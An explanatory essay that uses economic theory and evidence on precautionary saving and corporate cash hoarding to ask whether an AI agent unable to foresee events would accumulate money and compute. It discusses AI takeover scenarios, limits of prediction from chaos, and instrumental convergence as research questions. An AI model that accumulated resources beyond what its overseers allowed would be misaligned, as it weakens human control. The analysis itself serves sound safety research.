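# Precautionary saving, corporate cash hoarding and what they suggest about an AI's demand for money and compute

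## What do saving and cash holdings have to do with an AI in an unpredictable world?

Precautionary saving is the extra money people save because their future income is uncertain, compared with what they would save if they were sure to earn the average. Many companies also hold large balances of cash and short-term government debt, and firms whose cash flows vary widely tend to hold more. Economists have studied both habits for decades and developed theories of what causes them. In AI safety, those theories bear on whether an AI agent that cannot foresee what it will need would accumulate general-purpose resources, such as money and compute (computing capacity, whether owned chips or rented processing time).

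The question matters to a disagreement about how far ahead any intelligence could see.

### How far ahead can an intelligence see?

Some stories of AI takeover assume that the AI has enormous foresight. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, retells one in which a person talks to an AI locked in a box. One remark from the AI slightly changes the person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends in nanofactories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because the chain would have to pass through a chaotic system somewhere. In a chaotic system, small initial differences grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different outcomes, even when the rules are simple and fully known.

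*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows how fast this happens, using a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from its neighbours. Two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit its curved edge at slightly different angles. Reflection doubles the difference in angle, and the paths keep separating until they reach the next disk. If R is the radius and L the gap between disks, each bounce multiplies the distance between the paths by at least 2L/R, which here is 5. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than that, so no intelligence could predict the path much further. Even when better instruments are possible,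 a fivefold gain in precision extends the prediction by only one bounce.

Weather is the standard natural example of unpredictability. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the limit at about ten days, after which a detailed simulation does worse than a guess from the location's climate records. That figure is in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took the AI weather model GraphCast and adjusted its starting picture of the atmosphere until the forecast matched what had happened. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by 86 percent on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill to 33 days. The same starting conditions reduced the error by at most 21 percent in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, which suggests that much of the gain came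 from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. The adjustment also relied on knowing the outcome, and nobody yet knows whether a forecaster could find such starting conditions in real time.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the "butterfly effect", the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances, because their training data leave out fast, small-scale motion. This omission appears to help their forecasts. A version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time came much closer to showing the butterfly effect than one that steps forward 24 hours at a time, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Broad patterns can thus be predictable for days after the details are lost, so a planner who needs only the broad pattern can predict further ahead than the pinball arithmetic suggests.

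People are harder to predict than either, and most plans depend on people. AI Impacts reports that chaos among neurons typically sets in within a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain would soon diverge from the original in whatever the brain does chaotically. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the claim that human behaviour is unpredictable across the board "clearly false", and examines only whether some parts of behaviour are chaotic.

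### Prediction is not the same as control

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusions AI Impacts draws from it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it. He treats this as a sign that skill has a ceiling. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* drew nearly the opposite lesson. They argued that if a player can score almost indefinitely by avoiding those parts, the limit on prediction barely limits the score. One of them pointed to fusion reactors, where fast and fairly simple controllers confine a highly chaotic plasma. On this view, faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another.

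*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument would also rule out human planning, since chaos is common and planning needs prediction, yet humans do plan. AI Impacts concedes much of this on its page, acknowledging that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or steer it, and that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones.

The critics have the stronger argument about skill in general. The chaos argument still supports a narrower claim, that an AI could not make a long, exact plan in advance and expect events to follow it. The AI might still reach its goal by adjusting the plan along the way. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied that possibility in an economic model and found that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones when a decision-maker can adjust over time. A summary from the American Economic Association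 contrasts such a planner with a farmer, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it if the weather turns out badly.

Current forecasting scores do not show how much foresight an AI would have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records, and any physical limit on prediction would apply to both. According to Prospect, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as political revolutions. A reserve would be most useful in such events.

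### From poor foresight to reserves

An agent that changes its plans as events unfold needs resources to do so. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that a capable agent with a distant goal would want plans that still work when something unexpected happens, much as a traveller with taxi money can still reach the airport when the bus breaks down. If that is right, the chaos argument partly supports the opposite conclusion, because the less an AI can foresee, the more it might want reserves that would be useful in many different futures. This would be a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives money, energy and compute as examples of all-purpose resources, but warns that it takes "quite a bit of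 idealization" to treat any resource as useful for every end.

Holding reserves is only one response to an unpredictable world. An agent can also avoid unpredictable situations, as the pinball professionals do, react faster, or borrow when trouble comes. AI Impacts suggests that any planner has some reason to make its surroundings more orderly, which would lower the need for a reserve (and might be worrying for other reasons). To argue that an AI will stockpile because it cannot foresee events, one therefore has to explain when holding a reserve beats the alternatives, and by how much.

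People and firms are the best-studied agents that decide how much to set aside for a future they cannot predict, and they leave records that economists can examine. A household's saving depends on how badly it would suffer in a lean year, while a firm's cash depends on its lenders, its taxes and the interests of its managers. An AI might share some of these features or none, so a finding about households or firms applies to an AI only if whatever causes it is also present in the AI.

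### Risk, utility and the price of a reserve

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Tarsney's analysis, like most of the economics of saving, assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The numbers represent the agent's choices, so having a utility function doesn't imply having feelings.

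Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its income, so an income of $100 gives a utility of 10. If a coin toss between $36 and $164, or between $4 and $196, replaces the sure $100, the average income is still $100.

| Income | Average income | Expected utility if utility is the square root of income | Expected utility if utility equals income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for certain | $100 | 10 | 100 |
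| $36 or $164, equal odds | $100 | 9.4 | 100 |
| $4 or $196, equal odds | $100 | 8 | 100 |

Each step down the table is a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes an outcome more uncertain but leaves its average the same. The square-root agent likes each row less than the one above it, and would accept a sure $64 in place of the widest gamble because both give it a utility of 8. This agent is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Its utility function flattens as income rises, so the dollars lost in a bad outcome matter more to it than the dollars gained in a good one. The agent in the last column is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average and finds all three rows equally good.

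A risk-averse agent saves more against an income risk it cannot avoid only if it is also prudent, which means that the value of an extra dollar rises faster and faster as money runs short. Risk aversion alone determines only which gambles the agent would accept. Precautionary saving is the extra amount a prudent agent saves because of the risk. A household that would save $5 with a certain income of $100 next year, but saves $12 when that income might be $4 or $196, has precautionary saving of $7.

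All of this assumes that the agent knows the odds. Economists often distinguish risk, where the odds are known, as with a coin toss, from uncertainty, where nobody can state them with confidence. Chaotic systems can involve either. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, but that in messier systems the statistics also shift unpredictably.

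Holding reserves also costs money. A firm with $1,000 to invest for a year could buy a machine that earns 6 percent or short-term government debt that earns 2 percent. The debt is a liquid asset, meaning that the firm can exchange it quickly for almost anything else at little loss. Its carrying cost is the $40 in earnings the firm gives up by not buying the machine. But if the firm suddenly needs money at the end of the year, it can get only $700 for the machine in a hurried sale, a loss of $300. The firm is therefore weighing a certain loss of $40 against some chance of losing $300, and the debt is the better choice if that chance exceeds 40/300, or about 13 percent. Greater volatility, meaning wider variation in the firm's cash flow around its expected level, can raise the chance of an emergency above that level.

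This owner can be entirely risk-neutral. Nothing in the sum depends on disliking risk.

### Two distinctions

The household in these examples saves because of its preferences, while the firm saves because of its circumstances. The household is prudent, meaning that an extra dollar gains more value in a lean year than it loses in a rich one, so a riskier income makes a dollar saved for next year worth more on average. The firm sets money aside because a machine sold in a hurry fetches a poor price. In practice, another important reason for firms to save is costly external finance, which means that raising money from lenders or investors costs a firm more than using its own.

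The two motives for saving differ in what would remove them. If a buyer promised always to pay full price for the machine, the firm would have no further reason to hold government debt. A similar promise to buy the household's possessions at full value would leave most of its problem in place, because next year's income would be as risky as before. An AI trained to be perfectly risk-neutral might therefore still hold spare compute, if compute is hard to get when it is needed. An AI with a dependable supplier might also save, if its training had produced something like prudence and its future income remained risky.

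The other distinction is between having more wealth and holding the same wealth in a more flexible form. The household that puts aside $12 instead of $5 carries more wealth into the next year. The firm that chooses government debt over a machine starts with the same $1,000 either way, but keeps it in a more flexible form. The two are easy to confuse in company data, which economists often summarise with the cash ratio, a firm's cash and marketable securities divided by its total assets. A firm with $10,000 in assets, $1,000 of it in cash, can double its cash ratio from 10 to 20 percent by selling $1,000 of equipment at full value, without becoming richer.

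An AI could likewise trade a long reservation on one type of chip for credit it can spend on any computing service. It would then be better prepared for surprises without controlling more resources than before. Fears about AI systems gathering resources at human expense are mainly about growth in the total they control, and evidence that uncertainty makes agents prefer flexible assets does not by itself show that uncertainty makes them want more assets.

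## Why does a risky future income make some people save more?

The usual explanation comes from a model with two periods. A saver knows her income in the first period but not in the second. She can save some of her first income or borrow against her second, which counts as negative saving. For simplicity, suppose that savings earn no interest and that she cares equally about both periods. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, was the first to work out formally when this uncertainty makes someone save more. He called the extra amount the precautionary demand for saving.

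### What a dollar is worth now and later

Write u(c) for the utility of spending c dollars, and u′(c) for marginal utility, the extra utility from one more dollar. For a risk-averse person, marginal utility falls as spending rises. Moving a dollar from now to later costs her today's marginal utility and gains her later marginal utility. She should keep moving dollars until the two are equal. When she doesn't know her later income y, she has to use the average of later marginal utility over the possible outcomes, so her best level of saving s satisfies

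u′(income now − s) = average of u′(y + s)

A risk to later income can change her saving only by changing the right-hand side. Suppose she earns $100 now and $100 later, so that the two sides are equal when she saves nothing. If a mean-preserving spread replaces the later $100 with either $50 or $150 at even odds, an extra dollar later becomes worth more to her in the bad outcome and less in the good one. Its average value rises only if the increase in the bad outcome is larger than the decrease in the good one. That happens when she is prudent, meaning that her marginal utility is convex (it falls steeply at low levels of spending and more gently at high ones) and the third derivative of her utility function, u‴, is positive.

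With logarithmic utility, for example, marginal utility is 1/c. The average of 1/50 and 1/150 is 1/75, so the risk makes a later dollar as valuable to her as if she were sure to have only $75. She therefore saves, and the condition above becomes

1/(100 − s) = ½ × [1/(50 + s) + 1/(150 + s)]

This simplifies to s² + 100s − 1,250 = 0, which gives s = $11.24. She spends $88.76 now and either $61.24 or $161.24 later. All of the $11.24 is precautionary saving, because she would have saved nothing if she were certain to receive $100 later.

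Other utility functions give quite different results for the same risk. The table multiplies log utility by 10,000 to make the numbers readable, which doesn't affect any choice.

| Utility of spending c | Marginal utility at $50 | At $100 | At $150 | Average of $50 and $150 | Saving because of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: 10,000 × ln c | 200 | 100 | 67 | 133 | $11.24 |
| Quadratic: 400c − c² | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 | $0 |
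| Cubic: 40,000c − c³/3 | 37,500 | 30,000 | 17,500 | 27,500 | −$6.25 |
| Linear (risk-neutral): c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $0 |

The first three savers are all risk-averse. If they couldn't save, the log saver would accept a sure $86.60 instead of the gamble and the quadratic saver a sure $88.20, so they dislike it about equally. Yet the quadratic saver saves nothing, because her marginal utility is a straight line and the two outcomes cancel out when she averages over them. The cubic saver borrows $6.25 and spends it now. Risk aversion alone therefore does not produce precautionary saving, as Leland recognised. A dollar is worth the same to the risk-neutral saver whenever she spends it, so she has no reason to prefer one level of saving to another, with or without the risk.

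Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2008), in *Changes in Risk and the Demand for Saving*, prove that convex marginal utility (u‴ ≥ 0) is both necessary and sufficient for every mean-preserving spread in later income to raise saving, or at least not lower it. They also show that this condition is easy to misapply. A higher chance of losing one's job is not a mean-preserving spread, because it also lowers average income, and risk aversion is then enough to raise saving. If the later income is $100 with a one-in-five chance of falling to $50, the quadratic saver saves $5 because she expects to be poorer. The log saver saves $7.94. She would save $5 if her later income were certain to be $90, the new average, so only $2.94 is precautionary in this report's sense.

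Future income can also become riskier without any change in its average or variance, if very bad outcomes become possible and ordinary ones improve to balance them. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger show that convex marginal utility doesn't guarantee more saving in that case. The fourth derivative of the utility function must also be negative, as it is for log utility and most of the functions economists use.

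### Prudence and the precautionary premium

Leland's condition determines whether a risk raises saving, but not by how much. Kimball (1990), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, adapted the mathematics of risk aversion to supply a measure. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt had measured risk aversion by −u″/u′, the rate at which marginal utility falls, relative to its level. Kimball replaced each derivative with the next higher one and called the result, −u‴/u″, absolute prudence. He chose "prudence" to suggest a readiness to "prepare and forearm oneself".

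Each measure has a matching premium. The risk premium is the sure loss that would lower a person's utility as much as the risk does. The precautionary premium is the sure loss that would change her saving as much as the risk does. For small risks that leave the average unchanged, the formulas are nearly the same:

risk premium ≈ ½ × variance × (−u″/u′)

precautionary premium ≈ ½ × variance × (−u‴/u″)

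For log utility, absolute prudence is 2/c, or 0.02 at $100. The variance of a gamble between $50 and $150 is 2,500, so the precautionary premium is ½ × 2,500 × 0.02 = $25. The saver should act as if she were certain to lose $25 of later income. She would spread that loss evenly over the two periods, so the formula predicts she will save $12.50.

The true figure is $11.24 because saving makes her less prudent. The $25 is correct when she has saved nothing, but saving $11.24 raises her average later spending to $111.24, which lowers the premium to $22.47, and half of that is $11.24. For the same reason, a richer saver reacts less to a risk of a given size. A saver with log utility who earns $200 in each period saves $6.07 against a $50 swing in later income, while one who earns $1,000 saves about $1.25. If the swing grows in proportion to income, however, so does the saving. Precautionary saving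 in this model is therefore limited by the size of the risk and gives no reason to accumulate wealth indefinitely.

Drèze and Modigliani (1972), in *Consumption decisions under uncertainty*, divided the effect of an income risk on saving into two parts. Suppose an insurer offers to remove the log saver's risk in exchange for $12 of her later income. She accepts, since the most she would pay is $12.17. The sure loss of $12 hurts her about as much as the risk did, but she now saves $6 instead of $11.24. So about $6 of her original saving came from being worse off, and the other $5 came from the uncertainty itself.

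That second part is positive for anyone whose absolute risk aversion declines with wealth because, as Kimball shows, absolute prudence is greater than absolute risk aversion exactly when absolute risk aversion is declining. Declining risk aversion is also the main theoretical reason to think that people are prudent. Economists generally assume it because people put more money into risky investments as they become richer, and a risk-averse person who behaves that way must have convex marginal utility. Since this argument relies on the observed behavior of human investors, it gives no reason to expect prudence in an agent that doesn't behave that way.

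A choice between two lotteries illustrates prudence more intuitively. Suppose someone faces even odds of a rich year or a poor year, and must also accept a coin toss to win or lose $20 in one of them. A prudent person takes the coin toss in the rich year, when the loss would hurt less. Baiardi, Magnani and Menegatti (2019), in *The theory of precautionary saving*, survey several such interpretations and connect this one to saving. Saving doesn't remove the risk from a person's later income, but it makes her richer when she faces that risk.

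### When the reserve itself is risky

So far we have assumed that the saver knows exactly what her savings will be worth. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, noted that two well-known economists seemed to disagree because they had different risks in mind. Kenneth Boulding was thinking of a risk to income, which savings soften, and expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one. Alfred Marshall blamed the lack of thrift in earlier times on insecurity, since a stronger man might take what a peasant had saved. This is a risk to the savings themselves, so a person who saves more also has more to lose.

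If the log saver has $200 now, no later income, and savings that hold their value, she keeps $100 for later. She still keeps $100 if each saved dollar will instead become either 50 cents or $1.50, at even odds. She will then have either $50 or $150 to spend, the same spread that made her save an extra $11.24 before. Her saving doesn't change this time because her greater need for money in the bad outcome is exactly offset by the poorer return. In that outcome her marginal utility is 1/50, but a saved dollar delivers only half a dollar, so it is worth 0.5/50 = 0.01 to her. In the good outcome it is worth 1.5/150, which is also 0.01.

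With other utility functions, one of the two effects is stronger. Prudence makes the saver want more for the bad outcome, while risk aversion makes her want to put less into an asset that has become less reliable. For a saver with no other later income, a mean-preserving spread in the return is sure to raise saving only if relative prudence (absolute prudence multiplied by spending) exceeds 2. The table compares three savers, including one with the square-root utility from the earlier coin-toss example. All three face the same spread of $50 or $150 if they make no change.

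| Utility of spending c | Relative risk aversion | Relative prudence | Change in saving when later income is risky | Change in saving when the return is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √c | 0.5 | 1.5 | +$8.94 | −$3.47 |
| ln c | 1 | 2 | +$11.24 | $0 |
| −1/c | 2 | 3 | +$14.76 | +$7.18 |

Even the most prudent of these savers responds only half as strongly to risk in the return on savings as to risk in income. Economists also don't know whether most people's relative prudence is above or below 2. *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* (Heinzel and Peter, 2022) collects estimates that range from about 0.3 to more than 8.

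These results matter for any reserve whose future buying power is uncertain. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger point out that even a bond with no risk of default can lose real value through unexpected inflation. A stock of computer chips is riskier still if a new generation might make it nearly worthless. Greater uncertainty about what such a reserve will buy could lead a prudent owner to hold more, less or the same amount of it.

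The test is harder to pass when the saver will also have other income later, because relative prudence must then be multiplied by the reserve's share of later spending before it is compared with 2. With log utility, relative prudence is exactly 2, so any other later income brings the product below 2, and uncertainty about the return makes the saver save less.

### Attitudes to risk and attitudes to time

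So far, the function u has described both how much a person dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven spending over time. In this model, someone who strongly dislikes a gamble between $50 and $150 must also strongly dislike spending $50 this year and $150 next year, even when nothing is uncertain. A real person might strongly dislike one and not the other. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* (Kimball and Weil, 2003) treats the two traits separately. In its model, the saver first uses her attitude to risk to find the certain amount of later spending that she would like as much as the uncertain one. She then uses her attitude to uneven spending over time to weigh that certain amount against spending now.

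The attitude to time enters through the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, a measure of how readily someone shifts spending between periods when the terms for doing so change. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ and the elasticity is σ, then for small risks the strength of the precautionary motive is

γ × (1 + σ)

In the ordinary model σ is always 1/γ, so the formula gives γ + 1, the relative prudence in the table above. When σ and γ can vary separately, two people with the same dislike of gambles can save quite different amounts. For a saver with a relative risk aversion of 1 who faces the original income of $50 or $150, the small-risk formula predicts saving of $12.50 if her elasticity is 1, about $9.40 if it is 0.5, and about $18.80 if it is 2. A saver with a higher elasticity minds uneven spending over time less, so she responds more strongly when risk raises the value of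 a saved dollar.

Kimball and Weil also found that quadratic attitudes to risk no longer guarantee zero precautionary saving. The third-derivative test is therefore exact only for agents whose attitudes to risk and time are described by the same function. An agent's choices between gambles would not be enough to predict how much it saves.

The attitude to time matters even more when returns are risky. Selden and Wei (2018), in *Capital Risk*, argue that prudence is largely irrelevant in that case. Making a return riskier without raising its average works like lowering the interest rate, because the later spending that each saved dollar supports is now worth less to the saver. People whose elasticity is above 1 respond by saving less, and people whose elasticity is below 1 save more to make up the shortfall. The table of three savers also fits this pattern, since their elasticities are 2,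 1 and 0.5. The ordinary model can't show whether prudence or elasticity explains the pattern, because high relative prudence and low elasticity go together in it.

Selden and Wei mainly compare a saver who can buy only a safe asset with one who can also buy a risky asset with a higher average return. Access to the risky asset makes saving more rewarding, so for the standard utility functions total saving rises only if the elasticity is above 1. For the saver to also hold more of the safe asset, as a buffer against losses on the risky one, their example requires an elasticity of about 5, which they consider unrealistic. A saver may thus respond to a risky opportunity by saving more in total but holding less of the safe asset.

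### Borrowing limits can make an imprudent saver behave prudently

The quadratic saver has so far saved nothing against a risk to her income, but that changes if she might be unable to borrow. Suppose her income is either $50 or $150 in the second year and a certain $100 in a third. If she can borrow freely, she responds to a bad second year by borrowing $25 against the third, which lets her spend $75 in each of the two years. After a good second year, she spends $125 in each. Her marginal utility is 250 if the second year is bad and 150 if it is good. The average is 200, the same as in the first year, so she saves nothing.

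Now suppose that nobody will lend to her. The good outcome is unaffected, but in the bad one she has to live on $50 in the second year, which raises her marginal utility there to 300. The average rises to 225, so she saves $7.14 in the first year, even though her preferences are the same as before.

Carroll and Kimball (2001), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, prove a general version of this result using the value function, which gives the highest expected utility a person can reach from each level of wealth. When people can't borrow, the marginal value of wealth rises more steeply as wealth falls below the point where the borrowing limit starts to bind. This bend makes marginal value convex around that point, so the value function shows prudence there even when the utility function has none. With quadratic utility, the extra motive exists only at levels of wealth from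 which the limit might or might not bind. Someone certain to hit the limit, or certain to avoid it, can't change her chances by saving a little more. Carroll and Kimball suggest this may help explain why so many households name precaution as their most important reason for saving although relatively few report ever having been refused credit.

Prudent behaviour can therefore come from circumstances as well as from preferences. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Carroll and Kimball construct a case in which a particular income risk and a borrowing limit lead to identical spending at every level of wealth. A borrowing limit alone would still not make the risk-neutral saver save more, because a dollar is worth the same to her in every year. She would also need uses for money that bring her less per dollar as she spends more on them. Profitable investments of this kind can give a risk-neutral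 firm a reason to hold cash.

Adding risks or borrowing limits does not always increase saving. Carroll and Kimball describe a retired person who cannot borrow against future Social Security payments. With no other worries, she would spend all her savings and then live on the payments. If she might face large nursing-home bills late in life, she may save so much for them that the borrowing limit never matters. In the published version of the work, *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving* (2021), Carroll, Holm and Kimball confirm that once one risk or limit is present, another can weaken the precautionary motive at some levels of wealth.

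### Saving alongside other kinds of protection

Most people can protect themselves against a risky income in ways other than saving. Ventura and Horioka (2025) argue in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving* that prudence is neither necessary nor sufficient for precautionary saving once people can trade financial assets. In their first example, a saver with quadratic utility has an income of 4 now and either 2 or 6 later, at even odds. A risk-neutral trader will buy claims on her income at a fair price. She sells a claim that pays 4 in the good outcome, receives 2 for it today, and stores the 2, so she has 4 to spend in either outcome. Ventura and Horioka count the stored 2 as precautionary saving, though she has no prudence. In their second example, a saver with log utility is prudent but stores less as the risk grows, because she spends the money on a similar claim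 that pays out in the bad outcome.

Both examples are correct, but they depend on a narrow definition of saving. The quadratic saver spends 4 today, the same as she would without risk. She holds 2 in storage and owes 4 in the good outcome, a debt that averages 2, so her net wealth is unchanged. The log saver's spending today doesn't change either. With full insurance at a fair price, neither needs to build up more wealth, and the risk changes only what they hold. When Ventura and Horioka remove the log saver's tradable claim, she saves more as the risk increases, as the two-period model predicts.

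Insurance is rarely so complete or so cheap. Heinzel and Peter study a person who faces both a risky income and a possible loss, such as damage to her house. She can save, pay to make the loss less likely, or pay to make it smaller. A riskier income can make any one of these more attractive when it is used alone. When she can use all three, they partly replace one another. In some simulations, a riskier income leads her to spend less on preventing the loss, because saving and limiting the damage already protect her. Saving is fairly resistant to this substitution. An economist who looked only at her spending on prevention could conclude that she has negative prudence, when most of her response to the risk has gone into her savings.

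## How much do households save as a precaution?

Unlike the two-period saver, who faced a single risk once, a real household earns an uncertain income every year and can carry a reserve from one year to the next. Economists usually use the buffer-stock model, which Angus Deaton and Christopher Carroll developed in the early 1990s, to explain how households manage that reserve. In this model, a household can save as a precaution throughout its working life without ever becoming rich.

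### A target for wealth

The buffer-stock saver is both impatient and prudent. Carroll (1992) defines her as impatient if she would borrow against future earnings to spend more now when her income is certain. Impatience makes her want to spend her savings, while prudence makes her reluctant to let them fall too far. Prudence has a stronger effect as her savings shrink, because a small reserve leaves her more exposed to a bad year. The two motives balance at a target ratio of wealth to income. She saves when she is below the target and spends down her wealth when she is above it.

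Carroll and Toche's *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving* (2009) simplifies the model enough to give an exact formula for the target. Each year, the worker faces the same chance of losing her job for good, after which she has only her savings to live on. When that risk is higher, pay grows faster for workers who keep their jobs, by just enough to leave average future pay unchanged, so a higher risk only makes future pay more spread out (a mean-preserving spread).

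Suppose this worker has log utility, earns no interest, and values next year's utility 5 percent less than this year's. Suppose also that average future pay is level. If she has a 1 percent chance of losing the job each year, the formula gives a target of 2.66 years' pay.

She stops at the target because her caution and impatience balance there. With that much saved, she spends about 97 percent of her pay. If she lost her job, she would spend only about 13 percent of what she would have earned, so an extra dollar would be worth 7.3 times as much to her. A 1 percent chance of losing her job therefore raises the average value of a saved dollar by 6.3 percent. That just offsets the 5 percent by which she discounts the future and the 1 percent by which a dollar becomes less valuable to her as her pay rises. Losing her job would hurt less if she had more savings, so she spends savings down when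 they are above the target and adds to them when they are below it.

| Yearly chance of losing the job for good | Target, in years of pay, if she discounts the future by 5 percent a year | Target if she discounts it by 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 1 percent | 2.66 | 0.75 |
| 2 percent | 3.91 | 1.27 |
| 5 percent | 4.75 | 2.03 |
| 10 percent | 4.07 | 2.24 |

Greater risk usually raises the target, but by less and less. Raising the risk from 1 to 5 percent less than doubles the more patient worker's target. At 10 percent her target falls, because pay has to rise by 11 percent a year for those who keep their jobs, and a worker who expects such growth holds less relative to her pay. Carroll and Toche note this exception but expect greater uncertainty to raise either the target or the saving rate in most useful versions of the model.

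These targets are high because the job loss is permanent. In a version fitted to American incomes, where most setbacks are temporary, the average household holds about five months' income if incomes grow by 3 percent a year, and more than two years' income if they do not grow. Expected growth lowers saving, as impatience does, because people who expect to be richer want to spend some of the money now.

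Impatience is also what keeps the reserve from growing forever. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, show that for a whole population of such savers, wealth settles into a stable proportion to income if

(Rβ)^(1/γ) < G

Here R is 1 plus the interest rate, β is the weight on next year's utility relative to this year's, γ is relative risk aversion, and G is 1 plus the growth rate of income. (A target for each individual requires a somewhat stricter condition.) The left-hand side is the rate at which the saver would increase her spending if nothing were uncertain. With 4 percent interest and a γ of 2, a saver who cares equally about every future year meets the condition only if her income grows by more than 2 percent a year. If it grows more slowly, her wealth outgrows her income, even if that income is certain. Whether a long-lived agent of this kind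 accumulates without limit therefore depends mainly on how much it cares about the distant future, and uncertainty mostly affects the size of the buffer.

### Are people prudent?

The model assumes that people are prudent. Experimenters have tested this with lotteries much like the earlier choice between a rich year and a poor one. A prudent person attaches the coin toss to the larger prize. For *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions* (2014), Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen gave these choices to a large, representative sample of people in the Netherlands. Most of the choices were prudent, and people who made more of them tended to save more.

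*Prudential Saving* (Bostian and Heinzel, 2011), however, reviews an earlier experiment in which Deck and Schlesinger found that some subjects were imprudent. It also reports Ebert and Wiesen's criticism of such tests. Some of the lottery pairs had the same average and variance and differed only in whether the rare outcome was very good or very bad, so a subject who simply liked long shots would appear prudent.

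Lotteries also leave out time, so Bostian and Heinzel designed an experiment in which students had to save. Each student decided how much to save in each of a list of scenarios. Every scenario had an income now, an income later and an interest rate, and either the later income or the interest rate was risky. The experimenters then picked two scenarios at random, paid out the unsaved money at once, and paid the rest when the student came back at least a few days later. The sums ran from tens to hundreds of dollars.

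Excluding outliers, the students' average relative prudence was 3.90 and their average relative risk aversion was 2.06. That is more than enough prudence to produce precautionary saving, but students differed widely, and the experiment was a small pilot. Bostian and Heinzel also assumed that every student was prudent, so their results cannot show what share of people are. The model fitted badly until they accounted for students' spending outside the laboratory, so the students evidently treated the payments as part of their wider finances.

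Estimates based on household spending were very different. A prudent household that faces more uncertainty spends less now, so on average its spending then grows faster. Karen Dynan used this idea in 1993 to estimate prudence from American spending data. According to Bostian and Heinzel, she found relative prudence of only 0.14 to 0.16. With the most common utility functions, relative prudence equals relative risk aversion plus 1, so any risk-averse household should score above 1. Lee and Sawada later repeated the estimate, allowing for limits on borrowing, and found values between 0.84 and 1.09.

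The buffer-stock model gives a reason to distrust such low figures. Carroll and Toche point out that once households reach their targets, their spending grows as fast as their income, whatever their preferences. They use this to criticise estimates of how spending responds to interest rates, but the reasoning also applies here. Two workers with the same income growth but different risks would hold different buffers, yet their spending would grow at the same rate. Comparing their spending growth could therefore miss the prudence that led them to build those buffers.

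### From income risk to wealth

Economists can avoid this problem by looking at wealth itself. Most such studies of American households use the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same families for many years. Researchers measure how much each family's income varies over time, then check whether families with less stable incomes hold more wealth than others of similar age, education and average income.

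In *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth*, Carroll and Andrew Samwick found that households with less certain incomes hold more wealth. The link was weaker than it would be if people began saving for retirement early in life, and fitted buffer-stock behaviour better. In *How Important Is Precautionary Saving?* (1998), they estimated that families would hold 32 to 50 percent less wealth if all of them had incomes as secure as those of the safest group.

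That result depends heavily on a minority of families. When Carroll and Samwick excluded farmers and the self-employed, the precautionary share fell to roughly zero. They preferred to include these groups, arguing that people with such variable incomes provide the most useful evidence about how wealth responds to risk.

Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners*, took the opposite view. Business owners in their data had nearly three times the wealth of other households and nearly twice the income risk, but they also had other reasons to be wealthy. Only 30 percent had a private pension, compared with 54 percent of other households, so they had to save more for retirement. They were more likely to want to leave money to their heirs, and they often needed working capital. Risky businesses that survive also tend to pay well. If a study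 groups owners with employees, wealth will rise with risk even if nobody is saving as a precaution.

To test this, Hurst and colleagues studied 2,144 households headed by people aged 26 to 50, ages when precaution should be a stronger reason to save than retirement. They estimated how much less wealth these households would hold if they faced no income risk.

| Households | Estimated share of wealth due to income risk |
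|---|---|
| All households together | 47 percent |
| Households without a business | −4 percent (at most 12 percent) |
| Business owners | 33 percent |
| Business owners, not counting the value of the business | 15 percent |
| Business owners, using food spending to gauge long-run income | 8 percent |

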